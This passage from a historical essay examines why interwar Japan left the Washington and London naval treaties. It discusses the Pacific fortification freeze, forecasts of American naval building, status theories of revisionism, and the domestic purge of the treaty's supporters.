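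The day before, Hughes had suggested instead that either country could fortify its islands if it notified the other, which could then end the whole naval agreement. He eventually agreed to the freeze, excluding Hawaii, as part of a general settlement. Miura (三浦, 2025), in *強制外交の成功と失敗*, a study of coercive diplomacy in the journal of Japan's naval staff college, argues that the freeze left Japan the stronger navy in the western Pacific, which reassured it enough to accept the ratio.

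The American planners' rule of thumb was that a fleet lost 10 percent of its strength for every 1,000 nautical miles from its base, which gives a rough estimate of the freeze's effect. Guam is 1,356 miles from Yokohama, according to Time's *Windy Guam*. An American fleet with a full base at Guam would fight near Japan at about 86 percent of its strength, compared with 70 percent if its nearest base were 3,000 miles away.

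| Japanese strength for every 10 American | American margin near Japan, main base 3,000 miles away | American margin near Japan, main base at Guam |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 percent ahead | 44 percent ahead |
| 7 | Even | 23 percent ahead |
| 10 | 30 percent behind | 14 percent behind |

By this rule, Japan was as safe with 60 percent of American strength and no American base at Guam as it would have been with 74 percent and a base there. Kato Tomosaburo had therefore made a good trade, and the fleet faction was risking more than it could gain from a 70 percent ratio. Parity would have more than made up for losing the freeze on bases, but Japan left the treaties without getting parity.

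The freeze did not cover Japan's League mandate in the central Pacific. The League's rules banned fortifications and naval bases there, and a separate 1922 convention with the United States repeated the ban. The end of Article XIX freed Japan to fortify Formosa, the Bonins and its other home islands, but gave it no new rights in the mandate. In an interview with Jones (1935), in the month Japan's withdrawal from the League took effect, Navy Minister Osumi said Japan would continue to strictly observe its obligations in the mandated islands. Americans came to doubt that it was doing so, and in 1939 Time wrote of Japan's "alleged fortification" of the Carolines and Marshalls.

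### Why Japan was ready to lose it

Japan objected to the freeze on geographic grounds. In October 1936 a report from Tokyo, *Washington Treaty*, described the areas Japan had to leave unfortified, chiefly the Bonins, the Loochoos and Formosa, as vital to its home defence. That December the Press' *Fortifications in Pacific* (1936) relayed an article in the Tokyo newspaper Asahi, which noted that the treaty stopped Japan from fortifying islands within 500 miles of its shores but let the United States fortify Hawaii, 2,400 miles from its own. The article added that fleets could now strike much farther than in 1922.

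The British base at Singapore was another grievance. When Jones asked Osumi about it, Osumi conceded that it broke no treaty, then asked how Jones would feel in the Japanese people's position.

These complaints explain why officers disliked Article XIX, but not why they were willing to risk an American base at Guam. Most likely, they did not expect one. The United States had held the Philippines since 1898 without building a fleet base there, even in the two decades before the freeze. On 24 March 1934, three days before signing the Vinson-Trammell Act, Roosevelt signed another act that promised the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition. Congress was unlikely to spend heavily on a harbour it planned to give up.

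Tokyo may also have hoped to drop the ratio and keep the freeze, as Matsudaira had expected in 1934, but doing so depended on the other two powers.

### The failed attempt to renew the freeze

Britain tried to preserve the clause. In the winter of 1936 the British diplomat Sir Robert Craigie told Norman Davis that if Article XIX lapsed, Britain would face great pressure to fortify Hong Kong, which would provoke Japan and give it a pretext to fortify Formosa. Davis replied that the clause was "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had already broken in three or four places.

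In September Britain proposed that the three powers renew the article as a separate agreement, amended to let each modernise and extend its existing fortifications. Davis noticed that Britain had first wanted the clause to avoid fortifying Hong Kong, and now wanted to amend it so that it could fortify Hong Kong. Hornbeck's explanation in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, drawn from a talk with the British politician Lord Lothian, was that British leaders had lost faith in the League over the summer and decided to rearm.

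The American officials Davis consulted did not want to fortify anything. Admiral Standley said the United States was certainly not going to fortify Manila. Major General Stanley Embick of the army called the Philippines indefensible and described Corregidor, the island fortress in Manila Bay, as a refuge where the flag could be kept flying. They still opposed renewal. Davis thought Japan would use the talks to bring up a non-aggression pact that left it free to deal with the Soviet Union, and Standley suspected the Japanese were trying to arrange a trade. Dooman objected to returning an American concession when Japan was offering nothing for it.

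In its reply of 24 September, printed in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, the United States therefore declined to renew the article but added that it had "no present intention" of changing its Pacific fortifications. Navy Secretary Swanson sounded tougher in public. The Press' *Islands in the Pacific* (1936) reports him saying that fortifications must be met with other fortifications.

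Japan had still not answered on 18 November, when Eden told Parliament that only the Americans had replied (Hansard, 1936). In late December Asahi reported that Japan too would refuse to renew the article and would ask for a new agreement adapted to changed conditions. The article lapsed a few days later.

Japan had, in effect, kept the benefit of the freeze on Pacific bases without the naval ratio it had accepted in exchange. The American assurance was not binding, but it accurately described what the army and navy intended.

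### The Hepburn Board and the vote on Guam

The American navy changed its mind within two years. The Naval Expansion Act of 17 May 1938 required the Secretary of the Navy to appoint a board to study what new bases the fleet needed. In December the board, led by Rear Admiral Arthur Hepburn, recommended a major base at Guam, among many other projects. By then Japan was fighting a full-scale war in China.

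Early in 1939 the administration asked Congress to authorise $51.5 million for twelve bases, including $5 million to improve Guam's harbour for seaplanes and small craft. A New York report of 19 January, *American Defiance of Japan*, carried the New York Times' claim that Roosevelt had personally approved the measure. It also suggested that Japanese press threats to destroy the American navy if it fortified Guam had hastened the plan.

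The House of Representatives argued about Guam for three days. Opponents said any improvement would amount to fortification and provoke Japan. Hamilton Fish of New York called it "a dagger at the throat of Japan". Opponents also said that pushing the navy's defensive line so far west would extend American foreign policy. A supporter reportedly lost the proposal twenty votes by asking whether members were Americans or Japanese. The House struck out Guam by 205 to 168, then approved the other eleven bases by 368 to 4.

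A Japanese officer who predicted in 1934 that Congress would not build a base at Guam was right for years afterward. According to *The Philippines* (1941), a press article from that July, Congress first voted money for a naval base at Guam in 1941, after refusing for several years, and had done little to strengthen the Philippines until shortly before the article appeared. Japan captured Guam that December.

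But the same members of Congress who feared provoking Japan at Guam funded nearly every other base the navy wanted. American planners had also stopped relying on Guam alone. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, they expected new submarines and carriers with twice the cruising range of their predecessors to carry American power far across the Pacific. A fleet that could stay at sea longer had less need of a harbour near Japan, so the freeze was losing value whether or not it stayed in force.

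### How Tokyo judged American shipbuilding

The Japanese navy knew that the United States was richer. In 1927 Admiral Hilary Jones had threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth". Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi defended the London treaty in 1930 by arguing that failure to reach agreement would start a race Japan could not win.

The disagreement was over whether the Americans would spend that wealth on warships in peacetime. In October 1934, as Yamamoto was arriving in London, the Japanese government decided how officials should present the naval talks to the public. The instructions survive in a Tokyo trial file that also holds the Board of Information's *Official Announcements Concerning Foreign Relations* (1943). In its contribution, the navy told officials that if the talks failed, Japan "need not necessarily expect" a building race, given the domestic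 situation in the various countries. If a race did come, officials should tell the people not to fear it, because the authorities were confident of defending the country by independent measures. The government's version, adopted on 12 October, mentioned a "counter-plan" for a race but did not describe it. That same month, the General Staff ordered the design that became Yamato.

This was propaganda, and a navy trying to calm the public would have played down the danger whatever it believed. The same instructions told ministries to keep newspapers from reporting disagreements among the ministries. But the claim about other countries' domestic politics was plausible in 1934. According to Walsh's history for the U.S. Senate, before Roosevelt took office the Senate had voted 44 to 21 for a bill to build up to treaty strength, but the House did not act on it. Miura cites the historian Kawajiri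 Toru's view that America's failure even to impose economic sanctions over Manchuria persuaded Japanese leaders that America would take no serious action unless Japan threatened its vital interests, which strengthened those who wanted to leave the treaty.

Koiso's (小磯, 2015) study of how the Japanese navy saw the United States, *日本海軍の対米観と政策*, quotes a May 1934 document in which the navy's central staff described America as in a head-on clash with Japan over China. Five months later the navy was telling the public that the end of the treaties need not lead to an arms race. Its case therefore required America to be dangerous enough to justify parity but unlikely to build more ships in response. Both could be true, since a country might meddle in China and refuse to pay for a bigger fleet, but then the danger to Japan was smaller than the navy claimed.

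The Depression had also weakened the congressional thrift that some Japanese officers were counting on. The U.S. Naval Institute essay points out that governments in the 1920s thought cutting armaments would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s spending on warships seemed to revive the economy. Japan's own recovery had benefited from such spending.

### Officers who expected a race

Yamamoto had studied at Harvard and served as naval attaché in Washington. His biographers credit him with saying that anyone who had seen the car factories of Detroit and the oilfields of Texas knew that Japan could not win a naval race with America. His conduct in London is consistent with that view, since he discussed a building schedule, which he would have had little reason to do if he had thought a race harmless. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, he told Standley at the end of the 1934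 talks that he and Chatfield had a tentative schedule for 1937 to 1942 to take home to their governments.

Such officers had little room to argue in public, and Osumi had been removing the treaty's supporters from the navy. Even Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo, who had led the Tomozuru inquiry and later went to Washington as ambassador to try to prevent a war, spoke in the navy's usual terms. In a Tokyo lecture on 10 November 1934, he said that a growing country needed the strength to support its policies and that Japan should be the stabilising factor in the East (published in Miwa (三輪, 2014), *野村吉三郎「非常時と我が国防」*).

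After the treaties ended, the navy privately became more cautious about America. Nagano, who had led the delegation out of the London conference in January 1936, was navy minister by June. Koiso quotes him telling a retired admiral that the navy might keep up the appearance of preparing for war with Britain and the United States for the sake of morale and training, but that he wanted as little friction with them as possible. The German naval attaché, Paul Wenneker, reported that Japanese officers generally thought a war with America would be madness, because the two economies depended on each other and Japan was the more dependent. Japan bought much of its oil, scrap iron and machine tools from the United States.

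All of this was as true in 1934 as in 1936, but by 1936 the navy no longer needed an American threat to win an argument about the treaties.

### The American naval acts of 1938 and 1940

Congress voted three expansions of the fleet in just over two years. The tonnage in each act came on top of what the law already allowed:

| Tons authorised | 17 May 1938 | 14 June 1940 | 19 July 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
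| Battleships | 105,000 | 0 | 385,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 40,000 | 79,500 | 200,000 |
| Cruisers | 68,754 | 66,500 | 420,000 |
| Destroyers | 38,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Submarines | 13,658 | 21,000 | 70,000 |
| Total | 265,412 | 167,000 | 1,325,000 |

The act of July 1940 alone added more tonnage than the 1922 and 1930 treaties had allowed the entire American navy.

Japan's main programmes in these years were the third replenishment programme of 1937, of roughly 270,000 tons, and the fourth of 1939, of roughly 320,000. Between them they included four ships of the Yamato class and three large carriers. Adding up the programmes year by year shows how the comparison changed:

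| By the end of | New American tonnage | New Japanese tonnage | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 265,000 | 270,000 | 102 percent |
| 1939 | 265,000 | 590,000 | 222 percent |
| 1940 | 1,757,000 | 590,000 | 34 percent |

The first two rows make Japan's position look stronger than it was, because they leave out the ships America was still building under the Vinson-Trammell Act but include Japanese replacements for old ships. All three rows count planned ships, and most of those authorised in 1940 did not reach the fleet until 1943 or later. Japan also planned a larger fifth programme, but had built little of it when war came.

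For five years, the forecast that America would not race looked reasonable. It proved wrong mainly because France fell in June 1940, which no Japanese planner could have predicted in 1934. The United States then faced the possibility of a German-controlled Atlantic, and a month later Congress passed the largest of the three acts.

Keeping the Washington treaty might not have prevented this expansion. Article XXII let a power at war suspend its obligations if the war affected its naval security. The other powers were then to consult about temporary changes. Britain and France could have used the article in September 1939. If Japan had never denounced the treaty, its limits would have restrained American building in 1937 and 1938, but perhaps not for much longer.

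### Error, short war or indifference

Japan's officers understood American capacity but misjudged American will, and they kept misjudging it well after 1934. Koiso finds that in 1938 middle-ranking officers were arguing that the United States would stay neutral to hold the balance between the other powers. In 1939 the navy section of Imperial Headquarters judged that America could not carry economic pressure through, and even hoped to attract American capital. On 26 July that year the United States surprised Tokyo by giving notice that it was ending its commercial treaty with Japan.

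The error was avoidable in that experienced people warned against it. Hamaguchi and Yamamoto did so, and in October 1933 Wakatsuki predicted a disastrous naval race. But in 1934 they could point only to a risk, and the American fleet was still far below its treaty limits.

A bet on a short war would explain Kato Kanji's reasoning in 1921. If America would outbuild Japan as soon as fighting began, only the balance on the first day mattered. By that measure, leaving the treaties worked. In 1941 the Naval General Staff put Japan's fleet at about 70 percent of America's, the ratio the navy had wanted twenty years earlier. But the staff also expected the ratio to fall to about 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. The two treaties together had allowed Japan 64 percent overall, with no such decline once the Americans reached their limits. Leaving therefore gained Japan about six points for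 a short time, but was expected to put it more than thirty points behind the treaty ratio by 1944.

Those projections pushed Japan to fight while the ratio was still favorable, but they date from 1941, not 1934. Record, in a study of the 1941 decision for war, argues that Japan chose war when the alternatives were economic suffocation or giving up its empire on the Asian mainland. Japan did not face that choice in 1934. Its navy still thought war with America would be madness in 1936, so it probably had not left the treaties two years earlier in order to start one.

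Osumi's answers to Jones suggest that, as the minister responsible, he cared less about the forecast than the principle. He declined to speculate about what Japan would do without a treaty. When Jones asked whether Japan's finances would force it to cut naval spending, he answered that "a minimum of defence power is something absolute". He may simply have been guarding a negotiating position before the London conference, but that position did not depend on any estimate of how many ships the Americans would build.

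## Status grievance and the naval ratio

Osumi's appeal to principle in March 1935 was about rank as well as defence. He told Jones that the three leading sea powers should discard their prejudices and "stand on equal footing". Jones cited a newspaper report in which Admiral Suetsugu had called Japan easy to defend and hard to invade, and asked why Japan then claimed a navy as big as America's. Osumi would not comment, saying that newspapers were liable to misquote people, but he also said that Japan could no longer depend on the Washington treaty for its security.

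Japan's shift from demanding 70 percent of American tonnage to demanding parity is one of the better reasons to think that rank mattered. A ratio of 70 percent, unlike 60, was enough for a planner who had to hold off the American fleet. But it was hardly better than 60 for someone who resented ranking below Britain and the United States, because both ratios put Japan third.

The ratio could also be seen as a mark of status for Japan. It allowed Japan 1.8 times the capital-ship tonnage of France or Italy and made it the only Asian country among the top three naval powers. Concern for rank could thus be a reason to sign the treaty as well as to leave it, and political scientists disagree about when and why it changed from one to the other.

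### Ward, Mukherjee and Oh

In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), Ward asks why rising states sometimes turn against an international order under which they have prospered. Many states want a larger share of things like territory, ships or standing without objecting to the rules. Ward calls it "radical revisionism" when a state also rejects the rules and institutions themselves.

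He argues that this happens when people in the rising state conclude that the established powers will never accept it as an equal, whatever it does, a condition he calls "status immobility". In domestic politics, moderates then struggle to defend cooperation with powers that look prejudiced, while hardliners find it easier to justify defiance. Leaders may come to agree with the hardliners, give way to them to stay in office, or be replaced by them.

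In a 2019 *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* on his book (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues), Ward distinguishes rejecting an order from competing within it. A state that builds battleships to raise its rank still hopes that others will recognise it, while a state that rejects the order has given up that hope and is expressing anger. Japan did some of both. In October 1934 it asked for a treaty recognising it as an equal, but it had decided to end the existing one before the other powers could answer.

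Rohan Mukherjee concentrates on the institution that a rising power has to deal with. In LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he picks out two features. Openness is how easily newcomers can become leaders of the institution, and procedural fairness is how far it treats the rising power without bias. The United Nations Security Council is closed, for example, because it admits no new permanent members with a veto. The International Monetary Fund is more open because it ties votes to economic power. Mukherjee expects a different response to each combination:

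| | Fair rules | Unfair rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new leaders | Cooperate | Try to rewrite the rules |
| Closed to new leaders | Try to widen the criteria for leadership | Break the rules or leave |

Mukherjee's chapter *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022) argues that Japan accepted tighter limits in 1922, despite a growing American threat, to keep its place beside Britain and the United States. Participants in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the United States had offered to scrap far more tonnage than Japan, and thought this display of fairness had encouraged Japan to cooperate. In Mukherjee's account, the American Immigration Act of 1924 betrayed Japan's sacrifice, persuaded many moderates that the West would never regard Japan as an equal, and strengthened the treaty's opponents.

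Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, starts from the idea that a state can seek status by limiting its arms as well as by building them. He argues that Japan's leaders in the 1920s ranked countries by how civilised they were, with the Western powers at the top. Joining the naval treaties placed Japan beside those powers and above the rest of Asia, and its leaders thought this was worth accepting a smaller fleet. They did not believe that sovereignty required an equal fleet, and they counted sound public finances as part of national defence. Their opponents in the navy thought a sovereign country had a right to equal armaments and that anything less was a humiliation.

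Oh finds this opposing view in the navy as early as 1920 or 1921. He argues that it remained a minority view until the Depression of 1930–31 discredited the leaders who had made the exchange.

### The insults of 1919 and 1924

At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan asked the other powers to include a statement of racial equality in the League of Nations' founding document. Australia and the United States suspected that the clause was meant to open their countries to Japanese immigrants. Britain also opposed it, partly because of Australian pressure. President Woodrow Wilson then ruled that the proposal needed unanimous support, which ensured its defeat.

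Oh cites the historian Naoko Shimazu, who found that the proposal reflected Japan's insecurity towards Britain and the United States and had little to do with equality for weaker peoples. Japan looked down on Koreans and Chinese. The proposal's defeat still hurt Japan. Makino Nobuaki, one of the delegates, had told the conference that pride was among the most forceful causes of human action and that he was anxious about what a refusal might lead to.

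The second insult followed years of friction over Japanese immigrants in America. Ward lists earlier episodes in Good Authority's *Because China isn't 'Caucasian,' the U.S. is planning for a 'clash'* (2019). In 1906 San Francisco's school board ordered that Japanese pupils be segregated. Under an informal agreement of 1908, Japan restricted emigration so that the United States would not ban Japanese immigrants by law, as it had banned the Chinese. In 1913 California barred Japanese from owning land.

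The Immigration Act of 1924 ended that arrangement. It excluded anyone ineligible for American citizenship, and in 1922 the Supreme Court had ruled that Japanese were ineligible. President Calvin Coolidge objected to the exclusion but signed the Act. Protests broke out across Japan.

The Japanese government tried to calm the dispute. Shidehara Kijuro, who became foreign minister that year, thought that no protest would change American minds and that pressing the matter would only make the public in both countries angrier. He told Japan's ambassador not to reply to the American note. Within months the public anger had faded, and Japan's diplomats were cooperating with the United States again.

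### Testing the theories by their dates

If insults drove Japan away from naval limitation, the strongest reactions should have come soon after 1919 and 1924. The record looks different:

| Insult or rebuke | Japan's later decisions on naval limits |
|---|---|
| 1919: the racial equality clause fails | 1922: signs the Washington treaty at 60 percent |
| 1924: the United States bans Japanese immigration | 1927: takes part in the Geneva conference; 1930: signs the London treaty |
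| 1931–33: the League condemns the conquest of Manchuria | 1932: asks for less than parity in battleships; 1934: claims parity and gives notice |

Japan signed the Washington treaty less than three years after the defeat of its racial equality clause. It signed the London treaty six years after the Immigration Act, and its notice ending the Washington treaty came more than ten years after the Act.

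Oh uses these dates against both Ward and Mukherjee. He argues that Ward cannot explain why the two clearest signs of a racial barrier did not radicalise Japan. Since Ward traces a long series of slights from the nineteenth century to 1931, almost any later change of policy would follow a recent insult. Oh also disputes Ward's claim that Japan left the League in response to apparent discrimination. Citing the historian Kato Yoko, he says Japan's leaders did not firmly decide to leave until the army invaded the Chinese province of Rehe in February 1933. They expected the invasion to bring sanctions and near-certain expulsion. If so, Japan left to avoid punishment as well as to protest against prejudice.

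Ward can partly explain the timing. His theory is about a belief that built up gradually, so no single insult has to produce an immediate break. He argues that Japan began building an empire in the 1890s, long before Japanese people saw their country's rank as permanently blocked, and that they came to this belief only after a series of crises over race. By 1931, in his account, Japan was ready to see the League's criticism as further proof that the international order was rigged. He also accepts that the Depression and the invasion of Manchuria were important factors, and he attributes neither mainly to status.

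This makes the theory easier to reconcile with 1930 but harder to test. Without a measure of how many Japanese in, say, 1925 and 1933 thought their country was blocked from higher rank, Ward can always explain a delay by saying that too few people believed it yet. The theory also requires this belief to have changed policy through the personnel changes that followed the 1930 treaty, and those changes had several other causes.

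The dates fit Mukherjee's theory less well. According to Oh, Mukherjee classes the Washington system as closed but fair after 1922, and as closed and unfair from 1924 to 1930. His theory therefore implies that Japan would have challenged the naval treaties in the later 1920s. Instead, Japan negotiated at Geneva in 1927 and then signed in London. The Geneva conference failed mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed, and the London terms were better for Japan than those of 1922.

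Oh also questions Mukherjee's evidence for the effect of the Immigration Act. Mukherjee quotes a scholar, a journalist, newspapers, an American adviser to the Foreign Ministry and a member of the Diet. These sources show that the Act offended many people, but none of them made naval policy. In September 1928, four years after the Act, the navy's research committee on arms limitation reported that most of the navy believed the Washington system had benefited Japan.

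Mukherjee could reply that the Act started a slow process by strengthening the treaty's opponents, who needed ten years to win. That is plausible, but it depends on a struggle between groups inside Japan, which his theory leaves out. Ward, reviewing *Ascending Order* in 2023, points out that Mukherjee assumes each state acts as a single rational actor but then explains Japan's change through the victory of its militarists over its moderates. Ward also asks why a state that wants others to recognise its rank would expect to achieve this by walking out, which might isolate it instead.

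### What the Depression changed

Oh's explanation correctly predicts that Japan's leaders would cooperate in 1922 and 1930. They valued the treaties as a mark of rank and a way to save money. In December 1921 Kato Tomosaburo said that only the United States could lend Japan the money it needed. According to Oh, armaments fell from 47.8 percent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930.

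Cooperation was still popular in the summer of 1930, six years after the Immigration Act. Newspapers dismissed the admirals' objections to the London treaty as special pleading, and on 19 June a crowd at Tokyo Station cheered the returning delegates as heroes.

The slump then ruined the reputation of the whole programme. Prime Minister Hamaguchi had cut spending and returned Japan to the gold standard, which fixed the value of its currency in gold. His supporters saw this as another sign of great-power rank. When hardship followed in 1930 and 1931, the public turned against the leaders responsible for both the gold policy and the naval treaty, and people could do so without believing that the naval ratio had caused the Depression. Officers who had called restraint a humiliation for ten years suddenly had a much larger audience.

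This account also has difficulties, because neither the financial crisis set off by the 1923 earthquake nor the banking crisis of 1927 overturned Japan's foreign policy. Oh answers that only the Depression was severe enough to defeat people's expectations. But he gives no way of telling in advance how severe a crisis has to be, so his theory is open to the same objection he makes to Ward's. The link between the slump and the government's own gold policy does at least give a reason, independent of the outcome, why people blamed their leaders more in 1931 than in 1923.

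The conquest of Manchuria began in September 1931, in the middle of the slump, which makes it harder to judge the Depression's effect. Military success, as well as economic failure, may have changed opinion.

The timing is a further problem. Oh says the elite consensus had collapsed by 1932, but at Geneva that year Japan still asked for less than parity in battleships and heavy cruisers. The Depression may explain why the public stopped defending the treaties, but it doesn't explain why Japan went from demanding a better ratio to demanding equality. For that, Oh points to the purge of moderate officers in 1933 and 1934.

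### Matsudaira's complaint and Roosevelt's answer

During the London talks in November 1934, Davis told Ambassador Matsudaira that Japanese hostility to the ratio came from a misunderstanding. Matsudaira replied that the real cause was resentment of the Immigration Act, which the Japanese regarded as a deliberate attempt to mark them as an inferior race. They saw the same judgement in the naval ratio.

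Roosevelt did not believe it. Oh quotes him calling the constant references to the Act, whether by Japanese militarists or ambassadors, "nothing more or less than a smoke screen".

Roosevelt had good reasons for doubt. Matsudaira himself had helped negotiate the 1930 compromise six years after the Act passed, with the same law in force. Naval officers had also fought the ratio in 1921, before the Act existed, so it cannot have been the origin of their hostility. A complaint about immigration was also useful in a naval negotiation, because it put the American delegates on the defensive over a law they had no power to repeal.

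But Matsudaira was describing hostility among the Japanese people, and he may well have been right about that. The public probably knew little about the advantage an attacking fleet needed, but it could easily see a slight in a treaty that allowed Japan three ships for every five American ones, particularly when the United States refused to admit Japanese immigrants. The Act could have helped make the ratio unpopular without being the reason the government decided to leave.

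Saito's terms of March 1935 included both repeal of the Act and naval equality. If resentment of the Act had been the main reason for the demand for parity, Japan might have accepted a lower ratio in return for repeal.

### Motive, persuasion or bargaining

In his contribution to the Wohlforth and colleagues discussion, Kanti Bajpai asks how anyone can separate an emotional need for respect from strategic calculation. Prestige can itself be a source of power, so a government may seek rank to make itself safer. He also notes that Ward's five case studies draw on fewer than twenty primary sources, a thin basis for judging what people felt.

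Officials' internal documents are better evidence of motive than speeches, and some of the clearest were written by supporters of the treaty. Japan's delegates reported from Washington that the Americans had taken care "not to hurt our feelings or honor". Before the conference, the delegates had hoped to remove Japan's reputation as a militaristic nation. In 1927, Japan's chief delegates to Geneva argued that the country should continue to rank among the nations supporting peace. Concern for rank led these officials to support naval limitation.

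The navy's planners used race differently, treating American prejudice as a reason to expect a war, which supported a security argument for more ships. The national defence policy of February 1923, a year before the Immigration Act, described the exclusion of Japanese in California as deep-rooted and the quarrel over it as extremely difficult to solve.

A government that mainly wanted recognition should have valued a symbol of equality even if it gained no ships. Matsudaira's assurance that Japan would never build up to a common limit fits this well, as does his objection in October 1934 that any agreement to stay below the maximum would be "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". But a navy that wanted to keep its freedom to build would also have objected to such an agreement, and the General Staff was ordering the design for Yamato that month.

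If the navy used talk of national status to persuade the public, such talk should have grown when the navy needed public support. According to *Return to great power competition*, well-connected journalists spoke for the navy's two factions after the Washington conference, and the navy's own publicity campaign began only in mid-1933. Within months, Araki and Ishikawa were calling for parity or planning to leave the treaty. This timing suggests that the navy was using national pride to win support for a policy it already wanted. But the appeal could work only because many Japanese did resent their country's rank.

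Officers probably differed in how sincerely they felt the status grievance. Kato Kanji was almost certainly sincere. He called parity a sovereign right in 1921 and kept to that view for more than a decade. Around the time of the 1930 conference he said that the real issue was national prestige, and he blamed the Immigration Act on Japan's own timid diplomacy.

Osumi's motives are harder to judge. In March 1927, when the Immigration Act was already three years old, he insisted as vice-minister that Japan must have at least 70 percent in the smaller types of ship. In September 1933, as minister, he told an American news agency that Japan would demand new ratios at the next conference, and a year later his government demanded parity.

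## How the treaty's Japanese supporters lost power: the 1930 dispute, political murder and the Osumi purge

In 1930, officers who accepted naval limitation held the main posts in Japan's Navy Ministry, and from June one of them also headed the Naval General Staff. By the end of 1934 most of them had left active service. According to the domestic explanation, their removal led Japan to leave the treaties.

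Officers in the Ministry and the General Staff usually had different careers. In *「大角人事」再考*, a study of the retirements that Navy Minister Osumi ordered, Ota (太田, 2010) calculated how long senior officers had served in each. The eight navy ministers of 1912–36 had averaged six years and five months in the Ministry and two years and three months in the General Staff before taking office. The seven chiefs of the General Staff in the same years had averaged two years and seven months in the Ministry and four years and eight months in the General Staff. Removing the senior Ministry men therefore also removed the likely navy ministers of the following decade.

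The two groups also disagreed about what should decide the size of the fleet. Kato Tomosaburo thought the navy should follow the government's policy and live within the country's means. While he was in Washington, he advised colleagues to consider abolishing the General Staff and to prepare for a civilian navy minister, roughly on the British model. Kato Kanji wanted to follow the national defence policy, a secret document approved by the emperor, which set out the fleet Japan needed against the United States. Admiral Kobayashi Seizo, who shared Kato Tomosaburo's view, replied that the defence policy ought to change with circumstances. He wrote that the navy would end up like a skeleton in armour if it took the money for a full building programme during a slump.

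### The dispute over supreme command

Japan's constitution gave the emperor command of the army and navy (Article 11) and the power to determine their organisation and peacetime strength (Article 12). The chiefs of staff advised him on command without going through the cabinet. Prime Minister Hamaguchi's government held that the size of the fleet was a matter for ministers, because it depended on money and diplomacy. The General Staff answered that it could not plan a war without a say in the number of ships, so a cabinet that signed a treaty over its objection infringed the emperor's right of supreme command.

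Kato Kanji, then chief of the General Staff, put his objection to the emperor on 2 April 1930, the day after the cabinet approved the final instructions to its delegates in London. His objection was milder than the later slogan suggests. According to the diary of Nara Takeji, the emperor's chief military aide, which Ota quotes, Kato said only that Japan would need to revise the force levels and defence policy it had adopted in 1923, not that the American terms would make it impossible to defend Japan. The National Diet Library says people had thought at one point that he accepted the compromise.

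Watanabe (渡辺, 2019) argues in *昭和初年における海軍条約派の退潮* that the fleet faction repeatedly went back on points it had agreed. The study traces how Hori Teikichi, a treaty supporter who ran the Ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau during the dispute, lost his career. Hori blamed Suetsugu Nobumasa, the vice-chief of the General Staff. He recalled that Kato would come close to settling a question when Suetsugu was at home with nosebleeds, and that Suetsugu would reopen it on his return. Hori and Suetsugu were enemies, but Baron Harada Kumao noticed the same pattern. Harada gathered political news for Prince Saionji Kinmochi, the elder statesman who advised the emperor on choosing prime ministers.

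Some of the paperwork later disappeared. One officer testified that Kato had secretly destroyed an awkward memorandum. The navy also decided to burn a set of treaty records because it considered them bad for discipline, but Hori's friend Koga Mineichi smuggled them out and gave them to Hori.

The cabinet won the dispute. Hamaguchi had a majority in the Diet and the support of Saionji and most of the public. He also overcame opposition from the Privy Council, a body of senior advisers that reviewed treaties for the emperor. According to *平沼内閣運動と斎藤内閣期の政治* (Hotta 堀田, 1994), the council's defeat led its vice-president, Hiranuma Kiichiro, to begin trying to become prime minister with the help of the fleet faction and the Imperial Way faction, the army radicals around General Araki.

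The treaty's supporters also lost their strongest positions in the navy as a result of their victory. Takarabe Takeshi, the navy minister who had signed the treaty, resigned soon after Japan ratified it and lost his influence. Kato resigned as chief in June 1930 but remained on active service as a member of the Supreme War Council, where he could keep opposing limitation.

### The murders and the trials

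On 14 November 1930, six weeks after ratification, a young nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. He reportedly told the police that Hamaguchi had infringed the right of supreme command, but could not explain what that meant. Hamaguchi died of his wounds the following August.

The next murders came in 1932. Victoria (2022), in *Japan's Shōwa Restoration Movement*, describes a band that the press called the Blood Pledge Corps. Its leader, Inoue Nissho, was a former army spy who had trained in Zen. He drew up a list of twenty politicians, business leaders and court officials, and planned for each follower to kill one. On 9 February one follower shot Inoue Junnosuke, who had been Hamaguchi's finance minister. On 5 March another shot Dan Takuma, the head of the Mitsui business group. The band also included young naval officers who resented the Washington treaty, among other things. Inoue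 Nissho had kept them in reserve for a second wave of attacks. On 15 May a group made up mostly of young naval officers and cadets killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi.

These men hated the naval treaties, but they killed to take power from the parties and big business and return it to the emperor. They did not choose their victims for supporting the treaties. In 1930 Inukai had led the Seiyukai, the party that attacked the London treaty in the Diet. The killers did end party government. Saionji next recommended an elderly admiral, Saito Makoto, as prime minister, and no party leader headed a cabinet again until after the Second World War. Hamaguchi had overcome the General Staff and the Privy Council with a party majority behind him, and no prime minister after May 1932 had one.

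The authorities treated the killers leniently. Toyama Mitsuru, a nationalist with powerful friends, hid Inoue Nissho above a martial arts hall before Inoue gave himself up. Araki, the war minister, arranged a military police escort so that the police could not humiliate Inoue. In November 1934 a court sentenced Inoue to life in prison, but Toyama told Inoue's father that he would serve only three years. Inoue went free in 1940. When a naval court-martial tried the officers who had killed Inukai, the prosecutor asked for three death sentences, but the heaviest sentence was fifteen years.

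The court-martial also gave the treaty's opponents a public platform. Kobayashi Seizo wrote in 1933 that the trials had led soldiers and the political right to claim again that the London treaty would ruin the country. In September, with a verdict near, Kato sent documents about the 1930 dispute to the General Staff and asked that the chief see them. Ota thinks he was partly trying to help the defendants. The chief told him not to meddle, and Kato reluctantly agreed.

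### A prince at the General Staff

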